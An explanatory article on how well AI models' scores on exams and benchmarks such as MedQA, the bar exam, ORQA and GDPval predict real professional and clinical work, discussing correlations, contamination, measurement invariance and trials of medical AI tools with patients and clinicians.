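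Someone comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 can rely on the higher figure, since the newer model is probably better at both exams and work. A clinic choosing between two models from the same month should expect a figure closer to 0.59. Zhu points out that later models come with better data and training methods, so adjusting for date also removes real progress. The lower figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the only true one.

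The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Zhu adjusted all 12 benchmarks for date, the first factor's share of their common variation fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from -5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Counting each model only once gave a larger drop of 24.1 points.

### Occupational knowledge and occupational work

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) comes closer to comparing an exam directly with work. Its 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 occupations. An automated system drew them from the websites of regulators, licensing bodies, professional associations and similar organizations. One question asks what limit a veterinarian should observe for anesthetic gas in the air during large-animal surgery. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer, 2 parts per million over an hour, but GPT-5.4 did not.

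Five models have scores on both ORQA and GDPval. Their rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90, which means one pair of neighboring models switched places. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. The result was firmer with Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, where the correlation was 0.92 over eleven models. ORQA, a test of facts, therefore ranked models in nearly the same order as the two tests of long professional tasks.

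Some of that agreement probably comes from the choice of models. Krishnan and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, along with several free models that did poorly. Almost any sensible test would put GPT-3.5 Turbo near the bottom. Krishnan and colleagues did not adjust for release date, so it's unclear how well ORQA would separate leading models released around the same time.

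ORQA also shows that a high correlation reveals little about how high the scores are. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with only 62.4%, partly because Krishnan and colleagues had removed any question that three cheaper models could all answer. With web search, the leading models scored 78 to 80%. Design choices like these can raise or lower every model's score without changing the order much.

The overall score also hides large differences between jobs. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall, but it answered every question correctly for financial managers and none for actuaries or sheet metal workers. Each occupation has only a few questions, so these results are rough. Even so, an accounting firm and an actuarial firm could get very different results from the same model.

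*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a test for a particular occupation predicts GDPval scores better than generic benchmarks do. One AI model played workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and wrote requests those workers might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered 50 requests per occupation, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from a reference model, o3-mini.

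Scores on an occupation's test correlated with GDPval scores for the same occupation at 0.67 on average. The paper also reports a separate correlation of 0.67 between tests made from invented requests and tests made from real users' requests. Neither figure is a correlation between exams and work. The study's closest equivalent to exams is its generic benchmarks, and the occupational tests matched or beat them as predictors in most comparisons.

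That is some evidence for matching the test to the job, but a count of wins and ties doesn't measure how much the match helps. Wan and colleagues estimate that writing their requests cost under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. If a cheap test puts models in roughly the right order, a firm might use it to make a shortlist and spend its money on testing those models properly.

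The correlation of 0.67 is much lower than the 0.90 and 0.92 that Krishnan and colleagues found, but they compared total scores, while Wan and colleagues compared models within single occupations. GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so chance has more effect on how the models rank. Wan and colleagues also left out some of the most expensive leading models to save money, which narrows the range of ability and tends to lower the correlation.

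### Medical questions and clinical tasks

Far more studies exist in medicine. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 clinical results for 85 models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam. The Spearman correlation was 0.59. MedQA's average correlation with other medical question sets was higher, at 0.81.

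The correlation also varied with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management of patients | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from clinical texts | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA gives a patient's history in a paragraph and asks for the best answer, so it's not surprising that its scores predict performance at diagnosis better than at explaining a condition to a worried patient or planning months of care. The figures for treatment and for answering patients are less certain than they look, because they are based on only five and seven tasks, respectively.

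Two thirds of the measures behind what Kim and Yoon describe as real-world clinical performance were multiple choice. Board exams and quizzes supplied 39% of the results, and written case descriptions another 39%. MedQA correlated at 0.76 with tasks from board exams and 0.54 with those from case descriptions. The overall correlation of 0.59 therefore reflects a good deal of one exam predicting another, and it can't replace trials with patients.

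The method was also coarse, comparing an average of only 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, -0.5 or -1, and a random order has a one in six chance of a perfect correlation. Averaging over many tasks helps, but small differences between rows of the table mean little. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate missing benchmark scores, including 42% of the medical scores.

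Medical knowledge may not be the main reason for the correlation. Scores on GSM8K, which tests school-level arithmetic, correlated with clinical results at 0.54, and scores on HumanEval, which tests programming, at 0.52, both close to MedQA's 0.59. A general factor would explain this pattern, since models that were better at arithmetic and programming were usually better at medicine too. Release dates could also explain some of it, and Kim and Yoon did not adjust for them.

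### Where people fall on the scale

Kim and Yoon also compared the models with people, as the level inference requires, by adding doctors' results to a statistical model of the clinical tasks. Several versions of GPT-4 performed at or above the doctors' average. This is a human-level result, but the tasks were largely multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about managing a patient over months.

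Work tests don't fully solve the problem. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so Brand and Burnham would not take even high scores as a sign that AI can do a whole digital job from start to finish.

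It's also hard to mark a human level on an index built from models' scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to add people to Epoch AI's scale. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on science questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single number can't place people both above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the researchers switched to four separate scales.

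## Does a test built for people mean the same for a machine?

Taking a model's exam pass as proof of competence assumes that people who do well on the exam also do well at work. That assumption is weaker than one might guess for lawyers. The evidence is better for doctors, though the effect is small.

### How well the exams predict people's work

The most direct test of the bar exam comes from Nevada. Researchers obtained the first-time scores of 524 lawyers who had taken the exam there between 2014 and early 2020, and asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate them on 26 skills, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance from an average candidate to one at the 84th percentile) got ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. The 4% is a share of the five-point scale, or 0.2 points, which is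 about a tenth of the range from 3 to 5 where nearly all ratings fell.

The exam score alone never explained more than 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of at most about 0.35. Scores on the drafting tasks, which most resemble a junior lawyer's work, explained at most 3%. About half of the 84 participants who failed on their first attempt later got ratings at or above the average. Only 37% of the lawyers contacted took part, and they nominated their own raters, so friendly ratings may have hidden some real differences.

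Good lawyers can also fail the exam. In an earlier experiment, 16 practicing attorneys with "super lawyer" recognition took a simulated multiple-choice section, and none would have passed. Those who had practiced longest tended to get fewer questions right. The sample was small and the attorneys had no reason to try hard, but lawyers seem to lose some of what the exam measures while still doing the job well. Weatherford (2025), in *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, reports that Nevada's Supreme Court has approved a replacement for the state's bar exam that includes supervised work with clients.

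The Nevada researchers took their list of 26 skills from Shultz and Zedeck's *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, which studied the LSAT, the law school admission test, instead of the bar exam. Shultz and Zedeck tested 1,100 law school alumni and collected about 4,000 ratings of their work. The LSAT correlated at 0.42 with first-year law school grades, but it predicted only eight of the 26 skills, and its highest correlation with any of them was 0.15. According to the California Bar Journal, people with higher grades and test scores tended to be worse at networking and business development. A questionnaire about past behavior and interests correlated more strongly with overall effectiveness, at 0.38, than the LSAT did with any single skill.

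Medical researchers can compare exam scores with patient deaths, a more objective outcome than a colleague's opinion. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norcini and colleagues linked doctors' licensing scores to 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for conditions such as heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.51% lower odds of the patient dying in the hospital.

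Abulela and colleagues then reanalyzed the data to account for similarities among patients of the same doctor and among doctors in the same hospital. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. The reduction in the odds was 6%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 11%. About 2.7% of the patients died, so 6% lower odds would mean roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That matters across a whole country, but we can infer little from it about any one doctor.

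The reanalysis came from inside the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has a stake in the exam. Patients also weren't assigned to doctors at random, so high-scoring doctors may differ from others in ways the statistical controls missed. *Do the selection criteria of internal medicine residency program predict resident performance?* found that Step 2 scores predicted residents' results on knowledge tests throughout their training but were not a good predictor of their performance as residents.

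### The candidates who never get to practice

All these studies share a problem called range restriction. Researchers can only observe the work of people who got a license, not how the weakest candidates would have done. This lowers the correlation between exam scores and job performance, even if the exam is good at keeping out incompetent people.

Suppose that exam scores and quality of work would have a correlation r of 0.5 if every candidate were allowed to practice, but only the top half pass. Let k be the standard deviation of scores among those who pass divided by the standard deviation among all candidates, which is about 0.60 if scores follow a bell curve. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter around it, the correlation among those who pass is rk / √(1 - r² + r²k²), or about 0.33. A researcher who studied only licensed people would therefore underestimate the correlation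 by about a third.

If the alumni had come from the top half of candidates, running the same formula backward would raise the LSAT's best correlation for lawyers from 0.15 to about 0.24. Shultz and Zedeck report that admission test scores and college grades together correlate at 0.49 with law school grades, and that the correction raises this to between 0.5 and 0.6. The Nevada results needed less correction because the sample included people who had failed on their first try. It still left out those who never passed, and nobody knows how well they would have done as lawyers.

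Studies of models don't have this problem, since a researcher can give contract work to a model that failed the bar exam. These studies often include very weak models, which raises their correlations by widening the range of ability, just as licensing lowers the human ones by narrowing it. The average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found across models is therefore not evidence that exams predict models' work better than they predict people's.

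### The same score with different skills behind it

Before comparing two groups on a test, psychologists check for measurement invariance, the condition that a score stands for the same ability in both groups. Test-takers with the same ability should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. For people and models, this means P(X | θ, person) = P(X | θ, model), where X is the score and θ is the ability.

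No More Marking gives an example of how the same test can measure different things in different people. A student who does badly on a math exam full of word problems may be bad at math or may only be bad at the language. If language is the problem, a recent immigrant will score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at math, and a school that compares them by those scores will underestimate the immigrant's math ability.

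For models, the problem may be skills that the exam doesn't test at all. In an invented example, each year of law school adds 15 points to a student's exam score and 15 points to their skill with clients, because students learn doctrine in class and practice interviewing in a clinic. Developers in this example train models on more and more text, which greatly improves the models' exam scores but hardly affects their skill with clients.

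| Test-taker | Exam score | Skill with clients |
|---|---|---|
| Student after one year | 55 | 50 |
| Student after two years | 70 | 65 |
| Student after three years | 85 | 80 |
| Small model | 70 | 30 |
| Medium model | 85 | 33 |
| Large model | 95 | 35 |

For the students, subtracting 5 from the exam score gives their skill with clients exactly. The same rule predicts 90 for the large model, whose actual skill is 35. The exam could still be a fair test of legal knowledge for both groups. The error comes from inferring client skills from legal knowledge, because law school teaches students both, while the models learned mostly legal knowledge. As a measure of fitness to practice, the exam fails the invariance condition, since the large model outscores the third-year student but has less than half the student's skill. The exam still puts the models in the right order, so the ranking inference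 holds even though the level inference fails.

The Nevada results suggest that exam scores are much less closely connected to other skills among real lawyers than in the example. But a bar exam candidate has usually spent three years in law school, and a new lawyer often has a supervisor. A licensing board can accept a mediocre exam because there are other safeguards, none of which apply when a model takes the exam.

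Researchers can look for failures of invariance by comparing how people and AI systems do on different kinds of questions. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, provides such data. People got 87.2% right on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 71.3% on questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% and 85.6%. It led people by 7 points on relation questions and 14 on threshold questions, so a test writer could widen its overall lead by including more threshold questions.

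Percentages are misleading near the top of a scale, so this apparent failure of invariance may not be real. From the first kind of question to the second, people's odds of a right answer fell from 6.8 to 2.5, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 16.2 to 5.9. Both fell by a factor of 2.7, as one would expect if the model simply had more of the same ability. The odds for Claude Fable 5.1 fell by a factor of only 2.1. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a difference in percentages alone is weak evidence that a test measures something different in a machine.

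Some mismatches are larger. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes work by the psychologist Taylor Webb, who found that GPT-3 beat undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy. Webb then told the model a story about a genie who moves jewels between bottles, and asked it how to move gumballs between bowls with a posterboard and a cardboard tube. Its plans made no mechanical sense, although Webb says children solve such problems easily. GPT-3 is long out of date, so its failure is not evidence about current models, but it does show that a model can do well on one test and fail another when both seem to measure the same ability in people.

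Changing a test so that a model can take it may also change what it measures. Webb turned a visual puzzle test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, into sequences of numbers. Mitchell thought the study was well done but told Heaven that "solving digit matrices does not equate to solving Raven's problems," because using numbers removed the visual part of the task.

### Whether the models have seen the questions

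Contamination can break invariance. A model with the answers in its training data gets a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure, as does a person who has memorized the answer key.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence in AI Snake Oil came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The engineer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, all ten successes would be on the older problems about once in 185,000 times. The recent problems could have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 and none from after September 12. OpenAI said the training data ended in September 2021, and it's hard to see why the problems would have become so much harder that week. When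 given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though it had no internet access.

OpenAI checked its exams for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching the training data for exact matches. That method misses a question whose names and numbers differ from the training copy. But the two best-known exam passes were probably among those less exposed to contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI's partners apparently prepared a new bar exam, and that Microsoft and OpenAI used paywalled questions for the medical exam. Heaven points out that the model could still have trained on similar questions.

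Later results on new problems rule out recall as a general explanation for the success of the best AI systems, though in 2023 it was reasonable to suspect that recall explained much of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had failed easy new programming problems, but Kelly and colleagues mention that a Google DeepMind system performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest whose organizers write new problems each time. They also cite AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with computer-verified proofs that a model couldn't have memorized because they didn't exist before.

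AI systems did less well on research mathematics as of June 2026. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in the second batch of First Proof, a test of how useful AI is for research-level mathematics.

Contamination still matters for older public tests. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math problems, and models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems written by researchers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) say contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over time. They also describe a subtler form that doesn't require leaked questions. If developers keep whichever training methods raise scores on a popular benchmark, they end up with methods especially suited to that benchmark.

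So the age and secrecy of the questions matter a lot. MedQA's questions were on the open web by 2020, so a high score on it should be discounted, though how much is unknown. A high score on an exam that examiners wrote after the model's training ended should be discounted much less, although it can still overstate how well the model does with clients or patients.

### How benchmark builders justify their tests

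Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers check that benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those 445 papers.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from human exams and other existing sources. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck.

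A good exam for people can be a poor test for machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, which they say language models struggle with. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because that would waste students' time. But small changes in wording can affect a model's answer, so repeating a question in different words is informative for a model in a way it wouldn't be for most people.

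About 31% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Most AI benchmarks therefore lack evidence comparable to the link between medical licensing scores and patient deaths. The medical exam is better validated than the typical benchmark, but that validation applies to human doctors.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024, before tests such as OpenAI's GDPval. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, so the 53.4% measures how papers report their work more than how many benchmarks are sound.

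### Getting it right every time

Each question appears only once on a licensing exam because examiners expect a person who gets it right to get a close variant right too. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to test whether this holds for models.

The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try, but about 86% when they had to be right every time. They could solve every group when given four chances, so the drop did not come from a lack of ability. Individual models' consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

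Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model or a person who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that exposed weaknesses. Each original question had to cause at least one absurd-looking error in at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often a leading model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The result does show that a model can score very high on one attempt and still fail in ways that a human candidate with that score would be unlikely to.

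Consistency can also change which model looks best. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about land changes in four decades of satellite images, ran each model three times on 226 questions. DeepSeek Flash reached the right conclusion at least once on 203 questions, almost as many as Claude Opus 5.5, with 206. But it was right all three times on only 154, compared with 193 for Opus. Among the six leading models, requiring a right answer all three times lowered scores by 6.8 points on mapping questions and 2.4 points on questions they could answer by computing from recorded data.

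A licensing exam with a pass mark of 60% or 80% can't detect this kind of unreliability. A lawyer who misses one filing deadline in 30 has a serious problem, even if the other 29 filings were excellent.

### Predicting without measuring the same thing

Exam scores can be useful for prediction even when the exam doesn't measure the right ability, just as the image classifier used rulers to spot malignant lesions. An employer can use the scores to predict how well a model drafts contracts, but must first compare models' scores with the work those models produce.

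In the invented example above, a student's skill with clients equals the exam score minus 5. For all three models, it equals 16 plus a fifth of the exam score. A firm that knew this would correctly predict 35 for the large model. It would also see that raising a model's exam score from 85 to 95 adds only two points of skill with clients, and that the human pass mark has no special meaning for a model.

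Studies that correlate exam scores with work scores across many models provide the data to predict one from the other, but developers can change the relationship at any time. For example, practice questions and handbooks greatly raised the reactor operator exam scores of the small model that Hwang and colleagues tested. Someone using data from ordinary models would have predicted that it had also become much better at running a reactor, which practice questions may not achieve. The prediction is safest for models trained in much the same way as those in the original data, and it needs checking again whenever training methods change.

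Rather than predict how well a model will do a job, No More Marking prefers to give it the job for a few months and check the results, as employers do with people on probation. It has done something like this with its own work, assessing schoolchildren's writing. It found that AI was much quicker and more accurate than people at noticing when a teacher had accidentally uploaded a blank page, but that the ChatGPT of 2023 was worse than people at judging the writing.

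## From medical licensing exams to the care of patients

Clinics in Kenya have tried something close to the probation No More Marking recommends. They had an AI system check the work of some clinicians for several weeks, then asked the patients how they were. Other researchers have tested medical AI on written cases, with members of the public, and with patients waiting for an appointment.

A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts and tests only whether the model draws the right conclusion from them. For the model to help a patient recover, someone must also find out those facts, such as a recent trip abroad. The patient or clinician must then understand the conclusion and act on it, and the treatment must work.

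### The model on its own

Microsoft has built a test in which, unlike in MedQA, the model has to ask for the facts as well as make the diagnosis. Its preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. A physician or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case and asks for more information. A second AI model has the rest of the file and reveals a detail, such as a recent trip, only when asked about it directly. The test scores both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

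Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, accompanied by Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency department cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that physicians got 47% of the emergency cases right. On the journal's cases, they scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search.

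The physicians' score rose by more than half when they could look things up, so the human level in this comparison depends heavily on how much help people get. It also depends on who takes part. The physicians were generalists working alone, and Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. A hospital deciding whether MAI-DxO matches its current care would want a comparison with those specialists or teams.

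Syzov also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's simulated panel added a further gain. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These findings modestly support the ranking inference and fit the 0.59 correlation that Kim and Yoon found between MedQA and clinical tests.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that all of this took place in simulation. The model holding the case file answers clearly when asked the right question, but a real patient may have forgotten when the fever began or may not want to talk about drinking. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

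Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a model on the records of real cases that the emergency department had treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine reports that the model, a preview version of OpenAI's o1, outperformed practicing physicians using only the written records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that it "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

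Real notes are messier than exam questions, but a nurse or doctor has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. The study tests whether a model can reach a diagnosis from facts that professionals have collected. Someone at home with a bad headache has to supply the facts without that help.

### The model with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, and four others listed the medical conditions relevant to each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

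The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
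| The model mentioned one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People with an AI model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the AI users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

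The AI users were no better than the control group at judging how urgently the patient needed care, and no group of them was right more than 44.2% of the time. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases on average, although they could nearly always name a relevant condition.

Information got lost at two points, one of them between the user and the model. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

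The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was between the model's answer and the user's decision. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have done almost as well, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

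In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 72% as often as they did alone, and users named one at most half as often as the models mentioned one. Multiplying the models' 94.9% rate alone by these two fractions gives a rate of at most about 34% for users (0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50). The second loss was probably somewhat larger than this suggests, because some users may have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned.

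Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Medical training covers how to interview patients, but a model that passes the licensing exam may never have learned it.

To check whether exam questions on the same topics would have predicted the problem, they gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

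This is strong evidence against the level inference, because a passing score on a topic did not mean that people could get good advice on it. It's much weaker evidence about the ranking inference, because most of the comparison is between medical topics, and three models are too few to show whether higher-scoring models serve their users better. The exam scores were also noisy, with only about 24 questions per scenario, and noise weakens any correlation. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often alone and most often in conversation, but the conversation figures have margins of error of about 6 points each way, so the order could be due to chance.

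A cheaper test with simulated patients did not predict the failures either. The researchers had an AI model play the patient and ask one of the three models for advice. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. Microsoft's test also uses a model in place of a person, but that model only has to answer questions, not decide what to do.

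The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now old. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role, rather than worrying about their own symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. A newer system could help users by, for example, asking better questions.

### A system that interviews the patient

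Google's AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It chose its questions based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarized what the patient had said and invited corrections.

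Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers also compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

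AMIE therefore seems able to get from real patients much of the necessary information that users in Bean's trial often failed to provide. But the clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced their diagnoses, the 90% figure is too high. The lack of a significant difference in a sample of 100 patients also doesn't rule out a real difference.

The patients were probably easier to interview than most. They had to have English as their main language, a single non-emergency complaint, and a computer or other device larger than a phone. The study excluded patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies.

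A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. An event that happens zero times in 100 tries could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a busy health service. The physician also talked with each patient afterward and corrected any errors, and then the patient saw a clinician as planned. The patients never had to act on AMIE's advice alone, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen well among its suggestions. Without a comparison group, it also can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

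### The model beside a clinician

AI help doesn't always improve clinicians' decisions, even though clinicians should be better than patients at judging a model's suggestions. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI help did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which it barely improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

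Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, designed its AI Consult tool with this problem in mind. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most of its patients. The clinician collects the facts and makes the decision, and GPT-4o checks the medical record for mistakes as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means that the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore it.

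*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics from January to April 2025. About half the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

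Diagnostic errors were common without AI, so a tool had a lot of room to help. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 per 100. If that is a 16% reduction, clinicians without AI made a diagnostic error in roughly 35 of every 100 visits.

How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. The software ran silently for the second group so that Penda could compare the two. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each person how they compared with their peers. It had also made the software faster. The effect on errors then grew, and an exam score for GPT-4o couldn't have predicted this because the model was the same throughout.

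The model with the highest exam score would not necessarily have been the best choice either. Penda wanted advice to arrive before the clinician had moved on, and judged that speed mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models. Its earlier system, from 2019, gave reminders based on decision trees for common conditions and used no AI. Within a year of that system's introduction, alongside other efforts to improve care, Penda's adherence to medical guidelines was over 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%.

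The reviewing physicians saw only what clinicians wrote down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

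### Whether the patients recovered

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, which ran from April to July 2025 with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits.

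The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included patients returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

The panel reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that it considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

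One reason may be that clinicians often didn't follow the model's advice. In 1,000 cases where the model had raised a red alert, the panel rated about 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Another reason is that most patients in primary care recover anyway. About 98% of the patients in the control group had no treatment failure, so even much better decisions could help only a few of them.

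The raw percentages may also be misleading. They are slightly worse for the AI group, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult lowered the odds of treatment failure (odds ratio 0.77). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where more patients were in the AI group, the raw figures make AI look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate compares patients within the same clinic, and it favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

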